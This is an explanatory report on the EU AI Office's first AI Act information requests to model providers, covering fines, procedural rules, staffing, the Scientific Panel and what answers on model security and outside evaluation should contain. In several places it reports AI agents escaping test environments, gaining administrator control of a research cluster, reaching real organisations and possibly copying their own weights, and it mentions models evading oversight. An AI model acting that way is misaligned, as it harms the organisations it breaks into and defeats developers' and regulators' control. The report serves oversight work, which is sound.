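Mätzler reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than the title suggests. In EU competition law, the phrase is an established term for a request that companies can ignore without risking a fine. If it meant the same under the AI Act, the more than 30 companies that received the letters could have ignored them too.

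In competition cases, the Commission can ask for information "by simple request or by decision", according to Better Regulation's *Article 18 Requests for information*. A simple request has to mention only the penalties for incorrect or misleading answers, and a company may leave it unanswered. To force an answer, the Commission adopts a formal decision. It can then fine the company for an incomplete answer or for not answering, and add a penalty for each day of delay.

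The Commission followed this path with Eurofield, a company in the artificial turf business. After raiding several companies in the sector in June 2023, it sent Eurofield a simple request. It compared the reply with documents from the raids and suspected that Eurofield had left out information. The Commission raised its concerns and then sent a further request by formal decision, without yet imposing a fine. Eurofield's next answer was incomplete too, and in September 2025 the Commission fined Eurofield and its former parent company €172,000, according to HSF Kramer's *EC first fine for incomplete reply to request for information* (2025).

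Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* shows that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also distinguishes between "the simple request" and "the decision". EU legislators adopted that law two years before the AI Act, so they already knew how to write a two-step procedure.

Article 91 of the AI Act provides for a single kind of information request and requires that the provider "shall supply the information requested". Article 101 allows the European Commission to fine a provider that has "failed to comply with a request for a document or for information". A provider therefore has to answer the Commission's first letter, whatever its title.

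Lawyers who advise companies read the Act the same way. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, said in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request is "finable on its own". Wilson Sonsini (WSGR) warned its clients that failing to comply with a request may itself lead to a fine.

Euractiv gave a different account on 26 August. It reported that companies are legally obliged to answer, but that a company that does not answer risks a fine only after the Commission sends a second request. Euractiv did not attribute this to an official, and neither Article 91 nor Article 101 requires a second request. The most likely explanation is that Euractiv was describing how the Commission intends to proceed, and that the AI Office borrowed both the title and the two-step routine from older areas of EU law.

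A company fined for ignoring the first letter could still argue that the Commission never warned it about fines for not replying. Article 91 requires the letter to mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not the fines for failing to reply. Article 92, by contrast, requires a request for access to a model to mention the fines for refusing it. The company's argument would be stronger if the title also led it to believe that answering was voluntary.

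The lack of a warning about silence probably doesn't remove the duty to reply, because the Act states both the duty and the fine explicitly. Article 91 also differs from the competition rules in requiring the first letter to warn about incomplete answers. If there were no fine for silence, a company would risk a fine by sending half the documents but not by sending none, which legislators can hardly have intended. A court might still reduce a fine because of the missing warning, and a second letter stating the consequences of not replying would make any fine much easier to defend.

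The disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem to, because the Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and let it respond before imposing a fine. Even under the stricter reading, a company that doesn't reply to a request gets another warning before it has to pay.

### Testing a model

If the written answers are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office can test the model. Article 92 of the AI Act requires it to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, first. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and can request access to the model through an application programming interface (API, which lets software send prompts to the model and receive its answers) or by other technical means, including the source code.

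The AI Office normally has to request information before it carries out a compliance check. It can skip the request when it wants to investigate systemic risks from one of the most advanced models, particularly after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. In either case, it may first hold a structured dialogue about the company's internal tests and safeguards.

The AI Office's powers over models are weaker in one important respect than the Commission's powers in competition cases. Orrick points out that the Act doesn't directly let the Commission interview a model provider's staff or inspect its premises. But if a company builds an AI system on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office can supervise that system with the powers of a national market surveillance authority, which include site inspections.

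This makes it harder to catch a bad answer. The Commission noticed the gaps in Eurofield's reply because it already had documents from the raids. The AI Office has to check a model provider's answers against other sources, such as incident reports, what the company has published and what it said in earlier dialogues. The Office has also opened a reporting channel for whistleblowers, according to Mätzler, and an employee may be best placed to know that a reply left something out.

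### Requiring changes to a model

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measures "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, training-data summaries and authorised representatives
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern"
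- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

Although the Act calls these requests, companies have to obey them, because the Commission can fine a provider that does not.

The list allows the Commission to require compliance with Article 53 directly, but it omits Article 55, which contains the safety and security duties for the most advanced models. If a company's written answers showed that its model was poorly protected against theft, the Commission could not, on a literal reading, use the compliance power to make the company improve that protection. It would have to either evaluate the model first and find serious grounds for concern, or take the much harsher step of restricting or withdrawing the model. It could also fine the company for breaching Article 55, since Article 101 covers breaches of any relevant provision of the Act.

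The provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering safeguards during a structured dialogue. The Commission may then make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the rules. He thinks it could work well if the AI Office uses it early and openly, but he also thinks that accepting vague promises would teach companies that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

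### How large a fine can be

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for providers with turnover above €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
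| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €10 billion | €300 million | €300 million | 3% |

The cap is therefore highest relative to turnover for small companies. A start-up with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three quarters of its annual revenue, and Article 101 has no lower maximum for small firms. Christoph calculates that the cap for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion.

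These are maximums, and the actual fine must be proportionate to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also take into account any commitments the company has made under the Code of Practice, so signing the Code may help reduce a later fine. The Commission can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent infringement. In the Eurofield case, it considered the company at least negligent, and HSF Kramer concludes that a company should ask for clarification when it doesn't understand a question.

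The maximum fine is the same for failing to answer a request as for breaching the safety duties. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for companies that ignore information requests or deny access to a model, but Article 101 contains no such limit. Because fines must be proportionate, however, an unanswered request is unlikely to draw as large a fine as a missing risk assessment.

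Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers" without specifying whether that includes the parent company's turnover. Including it would matter greatly for a small AI developer inside a large group. In the Eurofield case, the Commission used the combined turnover of the company and its former parent.

The article also mentions a "periodic penalty payment", a sum that grows until the company complies, but it does not set a rate or expressly allow the Commission to impose the penalty. In competition law such a penalty can reach 5% of average daily turnover, and it is the obvious way to make an unwilling company answer. Without it, the AI Office would have only the threat of a single fine some months later.

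### From a request to a fine

The Commission published draft procedural rules in March 2026 and took comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). It adopted the final version on 20 July. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) confirms that the rules entered into force on 10 August. The first letters went out two weeks later.

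**Access to models.** To evaluate a model, the Commission adopts a decision that specifies the access it needs and the deadline. It can ask for access to the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine how the model behaves), the source code and the computers that host the model. This access can be as broad as that of the company's own employees. The Commission may also set minimum technical requirements, for instance on the model's speed, so a company can't obstruct an evaluation by providing a connection too slow to use.

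If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the provider or its competitors in at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests and commit to keeping what they learn confidential.

The Commission can request information, test a model or demand changes before it opens proceedings, and the August letters belong to this earlier stage. It opens proceedings only when it is considering a fine. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the case by a decision, but it can reopen the case later, for example if the company gave it misleading information or broke a binding commitment.

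The Commission must send the company preliminary findings that explain what it thinks the company did wrong. The company then has at least 21 days to respond in writing, in no more than 50 pages. The rules also set a minimum font size. Annexes don't count towards the page limit if they only provide evidence and are of reasonable length.

A company can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It gets every document those findings mention, with other parties' business secrets blacked out. The unredacted file normally goes only to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company names in advance, and they may not show it to the company. Even they cannot see some material, including the internal documents of the Commission and the Scientific Panel.

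The Commission can require companies to mark their business secrets and justify each claim. If a company doesn't, the Commission may treat the material as non-confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, it tells the company that it intends to disclose the information, and the company has a week to object. The Commission can overrule the objection, but it must give reasons and wait at least another week before disclosing anything. Companies have good reason to mark their secrets when they first answer a request, because those answers could later become part of the file in a formal case.

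**Time limits.** The Commission has five years to fine a company, counted from the day the infringement ends. Investigative steps, including information requests, restart the clock. If a breach ended in September 2026 and the Commission sent a request about it in September 2028, the period would run until September 2033 instead of September 2031. Further steps could extend it to September 2036 at the latest, not counting any time the case spends in court. An August letter can therefore have legal consequences for a company even if the AI Office takes years to follow it up.

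A company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### The industry's objections

CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, criticised much of the draft. Its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) calls for more time for companies to defend themselves, tighter limits on access to models and stronger protection for trade secrets. The Commission accepted some of these requests.

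| Subject | Draft | CCIA Europe's request | Final rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
| Length of the answer | 50 pages | Exceptions for complex cases | 50 pages |
| Time to object to disclosure of alleged secrets | One week | Longer for large or complex sets of documents | One week |
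| Outside experts | No formal way for providers to object | A right to object | Providers may submit reasoned observations |
| Interim measures | Allowed | Remove them, or add safeguards | Allowed |

The extra week is a modest gain. The change on experts is more useful, because a provider may know about an expert's ties to a competitor when the Commission doesn't. But the Commission can end an appointment on this ground only if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the Act's criteria.

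The Commission also made a small concession on live data. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft under which the Commission would decide how companies share information with it in real time. The final rules leave that decision with the Commission but let it first invite the provider to suggest another method.

The Commission conceded less on access to models. CCIA Europe wanted API access to be the preferred method and deeper access to be a last resort. It called access equal to that of a company's own employees a "dangerous precedent". The final rules still allow such access if it is appropriate to the aims of the evaluation. The Commission had reason to keep this power, because someone who can only send prompts to a model will probably miss problems that an employee with access to its internals could find. Security is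 also a reasonable worry, since each additional person with access to a model's weights makes a leak more likely.

The two sides also disagreed about logs. The Commission can require a provider to switch off any logging of what evaluators do with the model. Otherwise the company could see the test questions and perhaps prepare its next model for them. CCIA Europe replied that logs are a basic security measure and that switching them off could conflict with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55. The final rules allow logging to be switched off only as far as needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The break-ins disclosed in July and August make the objection harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had not been running its monitoring software on the tests from which its agents escaped. An evaluator who asks a company to stop recording a hacking test would need to monitor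 the model closely.

CCIA Europe's best legal argument concerned interim measures. In urgent cases, the rules let the Commission act against a provider before opening proceedings, based on an initial finding that the provider broke the law. The Commission can also keep a model off the market. CCIA Europe argued that the AI Act gives the Commission no such power over models, and that the Commission can't give itself that power through rules meant only to implement the Act. It also complained that the provider would have no right to be heard first.

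The Commission kept the power to impose interim measures anyway. The Act authorises it to adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for fining proceedings, and an order that keeps a product off the market before those proceedings begin fits neither description well. The Commission could argue that Article 93 already allows it to restrict or withdraw a model, and that an interim measure only does so faster. Even so, a company that received such an order would very likely go to court. It is also unclear what would happen if the company ignored the order, because Article 101 provides for fines when a provider disobeys a request under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures.

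## The AI Office's staff and its panel of 60 experts

A fairly small group of officials reads the answers to the August letters. In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. Virkkunen gave these figures to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who had asked, following the Mythos affair, whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, most of the safety staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

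The European Commission divides the Office into six units, some of which promote AI research and innovation. The AI Safety unit, which deals with the most advanced models, and the Regulation and Compliance unit do most of the enforcement. Together they employ 71 people, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, so about half of the Office's staff work on other things. The safety answers presumably go to AI Safety and the copyright answers to Regulation and Compliance, though the Commission has not described how it divides the work.

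Other published counts are lower, apparently because they cover only the safety unit. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reported 36 people in that unit in late July, and the New York Times reported about 40 in September.

### The 38 new posts

On 31 July McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The headline called them a new team, but the posts were probably still vacant. Politis reports that the Commission had advertised contract posts in the two enforcement units and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. The news site Forkast gives the closing date for applications to about 40 contract posts as 8 September, two weeks after the August letters went out. If these are the same jobs, most of the new staff will arrive too late to help with the first answers.

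The Office has had trouble recruiting before. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, published when the Office had about 125 staff, lists the head of the safety unit and the lead scientific adviser among the key leadership roles. It also describes some good hires for the safety unit, including Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AI Security Institute and Simon Möller from Google.

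At the end of July, the Commission announced Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser. He works on the safety, verification and control of systems that use AI. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, he will support the Office's scientific assessment of general-purpose models, including testing and evaluation. That should help the Office assess companies' answers about safety, because it has to decide whether a company's tests measure what the company claims.

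The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had also hired several external specialists to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. One was METR, which later investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

### Complaints and tips

By the start of enforcement the AI Office had opened three channels for reporting breaches, which the European Commission describes as confidential:

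- The Complaint Tool lets any person or organisation report a suspected breach by a provider of an AI system that the Office supervises.
- The Whistleblower Tool is for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models.
- A separate channel lets companies that build products on somebody else's model report that model's provider.

Companies that build on a model are well placed to notice missing documentation, which Article 53 entitles them to receive.

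None of the three is clearly meant for an author who believes a developer ignored her reservation of rights. The Commission describes the Complaint Tool as covering AI systems and does not mention complaints from the public about models. She could perhaps use it against a company that offers both a system and a model, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT, but it seems not to cover a developer that only publishes a model.

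### How the Commission chose the 60 experts

The Scientific Panel gives the Office access to more specialists than it could employ. Article 68 of the AI Act creates the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets out how it works. The panel is separate from the Advisory Forum, through which industry, civil society and academics give broader advice.

The Commission invited applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and appointed the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Enforcement began two months later. The Commission looked for expertise in areas such as testing what models can do, assessing their risks, cyberattacks, the security of AI companies and measuring training computation. Most members are academics, and the rest work for organisations linked to the public sector, independent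 research bodies or civil society.

The regulation caps the panel at 60 people, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least four-fifths must be nationals of countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Each country in the area should have between one and three members, provided that qualified people apply and the panel can still cover the fields it needs. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must choose the one from the underrepresented gender.

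The European Commission's published list is within these limits. It has 49 members from the European Economic Area, one more than the minimum for a panel of 60. Every EU country has at least one member, as do Norway and Iceland, but Liechtenstein has none. The other 11 include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and nationals of the United States, Britain and China.

### How independent the panel is

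Panel members serve in a personal capacity. During their term they may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, but a former employee of an AI company can join. The Commission publishes each member's declaration of interests, which must also cover relevant circumstances of close family.

A complete ban on contracts might have excluded many of the best candidates, because few people can test the most advanced models without some cooperation from the companies that make them. But the current wording leaves the AI Office to decide which contracts could affect a member's independence, and the Office itself needs the experts' help.

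The panel has close ties to the Commission. The AI Office provides its secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The Commission assigns members to tasks after consulting the chair, and the panel can adopt its rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. Members are paid for tasks that the AI Office requests. They may also prepare alerts on their own initiative at any time, but the regulation does not provide pay for that work.

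The Commission's list of panel members, last updated on 5 November, still includes Abate, the AI Office's scientific adviser, though his entry may be out of date. If he holds both roles, he advises the body that the panel is supposed to alert, even though the Act requires panel members to take instructions from nobody.

### The chair and the first meetings

The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Ireland as chair and Nicolas Moës of Belgium as vice-chair. Under the regulation, the panel recommends both by simple majority and the Commission appoints them. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and two of his colleagues there, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and José Hernández-Orallo, also sit on the panel, according to the University of Cambridge.

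At the start of August the European Commission said the panel had "recently held its first meeting". The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping control, the difficulty of monitoring them, and AI that improves itself. Its members first met in person on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

At the November meeting, the panel's 60 experts were still working out the scope of their first projects, on subjects that included evaluations, cyber risks and loss of control. This was slow given that the Commission had sent its first requests three months earlier, but less surprising given that the experts had other jobs and had held only one regular meeting before.

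### What a qualified alert does

The panel can issue a qualified alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. The second ground matters mainly for models below the 10^25 threshold, whose providers have no automatic duty to notify the Commission.

An alert must give a contact point for the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the panel's reasons. At least a simple majority of the members must approve it, which means 31 votes on a full panel. Recital 10 of the regulation justifies this requirement by the consequences an alert could have for a provider. The panel then submits the alert through a secure online interface, which it can also use to correct or withdraw the alert.

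The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to evaluate it and decide what to do. It can request information, test the model, demand changes, or close the alert without further action. If it asks the panel for more evidence, the alert counts as incomplete until the evidence arrives, so the decision can take longer than two weeks. The Office must inform the AI Board before it acts.

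The panel can force the Office to make a decision, but not to open an investigation. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for help getting information from a company, but not when it closes an alert.

### How the panel can ask for company information

The panel has no power to write to a company itself. It has to ask the Commission to send a request under Article 91, and the procedure is fairly demanding:

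1. The Commission appoints a panel member as rapporteur, the person who leads a particular task.
2. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, authorises the rapporteur to ask for the information.
3. The rapporteur shows that the task would be impossible without the information, and that the request covers no more than the task needs.
4. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account.
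5. If the Office agrees, it may prepare a request for the Commission to send to the company.

On the panel, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, can see the reply, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first declare what the information is for and describe how the group will keep it confidential. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security problem.

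These access rules apply to information that the Commission requested on the panel's behalf. The Commission sent the August letters on its own behalf, so the rules give the panel no automatic right to read the answers. The Office could still ask particular members for advice on those answers, since supporting enforcement is the panel's main job.

### From a concern to a test

Suppose a panel member who studies cyberattacks tests a new model and finds that it can break into control software that European water companies use. The provider has already told the Commission that the model carries systemic risk but has published nothing about this ability.

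An expert on the panel who is concerned about a provider's model can start preparing an alert at once. If two colleagues support her, the three can ask the chair to have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside researchers. The Commission would have to publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so the provider would probably learn of her concern before the panel voted.

If she also wanted the provider's own test results, she would need to be appointed rapporteur and have the support of 19 other members, assuming she votes for her own request. The Office could take two weeks to decide, and the provider would then need time to reply. If she had solid evidence from her own tests, she would do better to go straight to the vote on the alert.

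If 31 members vote in favour, the alert goes to the AI Office. Written questions might be enough if the provider had already found and fixed the problem. But because the model already carries systemic risk, the Office can go directly to an evaluation under Article 92 after consulting the AI Board. The secretariat, in consultation with the chair, appoints a rapporteur and two contributors to advise on it.

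The Commission then adopts its decision on access to the model, and it may appoint the panel member who raised the alarm as one of the testers. If it does, it must consider whether the appointment would compromise any panel task she already has and, if so, give that task to a colleague.

If the vote were quick and the file complete, the decision to test could come within a month of her discovery. The test has no fixed time limit. The model could stay on sale throughout, unless the Commission used its stronger powers to restrict it.

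### Whether the panel prompted the August requests

No public source shows that the panel asked for the August requests or had issued a qualified alert by early December 2026. The panel first met only weeks before the requests went out.

An alert could exist without the public knowing. The regulation requires the secretariat to publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except for confidential material, but does not specifically mention alerts. However, the Commission described the panel's work in some detail on 25 November and did not mention an alert.

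After the special meeting in October, panel members supplied questions for the AI Office's later letters to OpenAI and Anthropic requesting information about their models' break-ins. The Commission does not mention a rapporteur or a vote by a third of the members in its account, so this may have been ordinary advice. Such informal help is quicker than the official procedure and may turn out to be the panel's usual way of influencing requests.

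### Enough staff for more than 30 sets of answers?

The AI Office's two enforcement units have 71 people, slightly more than two for each company that received a letter. They also handle incident reports, review companies' risk-management frameworks, hold technical compliance dialogues and supervise some AI systems. Transformer counted well over 100 responsibilities for the Office as a whole.

On 18 May, before enforcement began, Brando Benifei, Axel Voss, Kim van Sparrentak and two other members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission that the Office's resources did "not appear aligned with the scale and complexity" of its tasks. Voss belongs to the same German party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, so the complaint does not come only from her opponents. After the summer's break-ins, he said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act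 Newsletter #112*).

Christoph compares the Office unfavourably with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, which had more staff and years of experience in competition cases to draw on. He also cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Filling all of the roughly 40 new posts would bring the two enforcement units to about 110 people, some of whom work on other parts of the AI Act.

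Virkkunen, answering Müller for the Commission, said that the Office has technically trained staff and can call on ENISA for help with cybersecurity. She also pointed out that once the powers took effect, companies would have to answer requests and, where necessary, give access to their models. This is a fair point, because officials who can compel an answer spend less time persuading companies to give one. The year of dialogues also helps, because the Office's staff had already learned something from them about how providers of the most advanced models manage risk.

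The workload is also uneven. The duties in Article 55 cover only models with systemic risk, so the safety unit has to assess only some of the 30 companies, although their answers are likely to be longer and more technical.

The Office probably has enough people to read the answers, compare them and find obvious gaps. The critics have a stronger case that it lacks the staff to check whether the answers are true, which can mean repeating a company's tests or running new ones. Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models, so more money would not solve the shortage quickly. Several groups have since asked the EU to build its own capacity to verify companies' claims.

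Chloé Touzet, policy lead at the safety organisation SaferAI, argued in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that an Office with only about 35 people on enforcement should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Writing to more than 30 companies at once goes somewhat against that advice, but letters take little work to send, and the Office can still give most of its time to a handful of the replies.

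## Late August 2026: the questions about safety and security

The Commission has not published the letters it sent to model providers in August 2026. The public knows about the questions only from technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen, from Commission spokespeople, and from a lawyer whose firm represents some of the providers.

### When the letters went out

That lawyer, Mätzler, says the AI Office sent the requests on Monday 24 August. His account is the best evidence for the date, and he was well placed to know because his firm, Prighter, represents general-purpose AI providers in their dealings with the AI Office. Two days later, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. Borak reported the requests the same day, citing a Commission spokesman.

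Some later accounts give the wrong date for when the requests were sent. Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, and the Commission discussed them with the wider press on Tuesday 1 September. Most general news coverage dates from that Tuesday. Borsa Italiana's *Ue chiede informazioni a 30 aziende settore dopo ondata di incidenti*, for example, reported the requests that afternoon without mentioning when they had gone out, so a reader could easily assume it was the same day. Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the Commission sent them on 1 September, but that can't be right, because Euractiv and MLex had reported them six days earlier. Accounts that give 29 August have probably used the date of Virkkunen's post.

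A few letters may have gone out after the 24th, since Mätzler may know only about those his firm handled. But the spokesman mentioned more than 30 recipients on the 26th, so most letters must have gone out by then.

### Two sets of questions

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the questionnaires were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post, reports that the Commission set out two parallel tracks at the 1 September briefing, one on the safety of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, a 3 September news report, divides the requests the same way. Transparency here mainly means the public summaries of training data, which belong with the copyright questions.

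Accounts differ on how the safety and copyright questions were divided among the letters. Euractiv describes safety requests to some developers of the most advanced models and copyright requests to more than 30 companies. Borak's report suggests that all 30 or so companies had to answer questions on both subjects. Mätzler describes requests to general-purpose AI providers, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk.

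Mätzler's version fits the law best, because the AI Office would have little reason to ask a provider without Article 55 duties how it guards against theft. If he is right, "more than 30" is the total, and fewer companies received the safety questions. The Commission has not said how many.

### The form of the letters and the deadline

Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Officials seem to have used this description in public too, since TIC's en la Web quotes the Commission as declining to name the recipients because these were "simple RFIs". Companies still have to answer the requests.

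From the letters, Mätzler concludes that the AI Office expects providers to have used the year before enforcement to prepare. They should have:

- checked whether their models count as general-purpose models and whether they carry systemic risk
- drafted the documentation
- appointed a representative in the EU
- signed the Code of Practice, or found another way of complying with its three chapters.

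The last item goes further than the law does, because a company that hasn't signed the Code need not follow its chapters. If Mätzler has read the letters correctly, the AI Office uses those chapters to assess every provider. Meta, which refused to sign, would then have to explain its security and testing under much the same headings as OpenAI or Anthropic. Mätzler's firm sells representation to providers, so it benefits commercially from a demanding reading of the letters. Still, the reading is plausible, since the AI Office has no other detailed standard to compare answers with.

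Article 91 required each letter to state a deadline, but neither the Commission nor any recipient has made the deadlines public. On 2 December, Mätzler wrote about lessons from how providers had managed the requests, which suggests that at least some had replied by then.

### What the AI Office wanted to know

Virkkunen named four subjects in her interview with Euractiv: protecting models against theft, the access developers give outside evaluators, what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after public release. In October she again described the requests as covering "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", in remarks that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reproduces from Euronews. By then the AI Office had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about their models' break-ins, so she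 may have meant both rounds.

Each subject corresponds to a duty in Article 55 and to a commitment in the Code's safety and security chapter.

| Subject | Duty in Article 55 | Commitment in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | Security mitigations (Commitment 6) |
| Access for outside evaluators | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | Independent external evaluation, as part of risk analysis (Commitment 3) |
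| Outside safety recommendations | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Model reports to the AI Office (Commitment 7) |
| Monitoring after release | Reducing risks from use, and tracking serious incidents | Post-market monitoring (Commitment 3) and incident reporting (Commitment 9) |

Virkkunen's list may be incomplete. She did not mention serious incident reporting or the results of companies' own tests for dangerous abilities, both of which fall under Article 55. Mätzler's description of the additional questions is broad enough to include them.

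No company has published its reply either, so the duties themselves are the best guide to what a good answer would contain.

### Theft by people or by AI

A model's weights are computer files. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot get the copy back. The company's other safeguards, such as filters and bans on abusive accounts, do not apply to that copy. This is why Article 55 lists cybersecurity as a separate duty.

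Virkkunen told Euractiv that the main concern was how companies stop humans or AI from stealing a model. Theft by AI could mean that one model hacks into the computers that hold another, or that a model copies its own weights to a machine its developer doesn't control.

Under the Code, a signatory must first set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and outside attackers without state backing. The Code treats a model that tries to copy itself out of the company as an insider threat, and the defences it lists against insiders include background checks on staff and sandboxes around models. ASIS's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, written for security professionals, also picks out more ordinary measures, such as multi-factor authentication and limits on sharing accounts and devices, and notes that the Code requires physical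 security.

A full answer would start with the security goal and say plainly which attackers the company does *not* expect to stop. For most developers that list would probably include the intelligence service of a major state. The answer would then cover:

- every place where the company stores the weights, and who can read them there
- who can enter the data centres, including those the company rents
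- what stops a large file from leaving the network
- what outside security testers found, and which of the problems the company has since fixed.

The point about large files is a useful check because the arithmetic is simple. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. If the computers that hold it can send out only 10 megabits per second, a thief needs just over nine days to copy the whole model, which gives the company time to notice. At 10 gigabits per second, the theft takes less than a quarter of an hour. If a company can't tell the AI Office its limit on outgoing data, it probably doesn't have one.

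A weak answer would consist of a security certificate and general language about best practice. It might also cover only human hackers and leave out the developer's own AI agents. That would have been a serious omission in August 2026, a few weeks after OpenAI's agents had gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. Rented data centres are another likely gap, because a developer that relies on a cloud company's assurances may know little about who can enter the building.

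Companies have a legitimate reason to be brief here. A document that explains where the weights are and how the company guards them would be very useful to a thief, and sending it to Brussels creates one more copy to protect. A company could reasonably ask for a secure way to hand over the most sensitive parts, but leaving them out without saying so would be unreasonable.

The Code's security commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. This exemption could matter for companies slightly behind the leaders, and more companies can invoke it as freely available models improve. The duty in Article 55 has no such exception, so a company relying on the exemption should at least show the comparison behind its claim.

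### Access for outside evaluators

Article 55 requires providers to test their models, but not to use outside evaluators. The Code requires its signatories to bring in qualified independent evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody suitable. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model so that testing continues.

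The kind of access matters at least as much as the number of evaluators. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon. If she has only the version that customers use, it will probably refuse, and she learns only that it refuses the prompts she tried. To find out what the model is capable of, or what a more persistent user could get out of it, she needs a version with few or no safeguards, and preferably the model's written reasoning as well. The Code therefore requires signatories to give both to the evaluators who test models after release.

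A full answer would list each outside evaluation with its dates, the version tested, the form of access and the time allowed. It would also say who chose the subject, who paid, and whether the contract let the company edit or delay the results. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why these terms matter, because OpenAI set the scope and left out whether its safeguards were good enough.

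By contrast, the AI Office would learn very little from a list of well-known partner organisations. It would also learn very little from a statement that outside experts tested the model before launch, if they had three days with the customers' version and the company had already set the release date.

Companies that have not signed the Code can argue that the Act never mentions outside evaluators. That is a fair reading, but Article 55 also requires evaluation by state-of-the-art methods. The AI Office could reply that independent testing has become part of the state of the art because most of the leading developers have committed to it. Nobody has tested this point in court.

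Giving outside evaluators more access also carries risks. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the exercises from which Anthropic's and Meta's models reached real organisations. A careful answer would therefore also cover who checks that an outside evaluator's test environment is closed, and who watches the test while it runs.

### Outside safety recommendations

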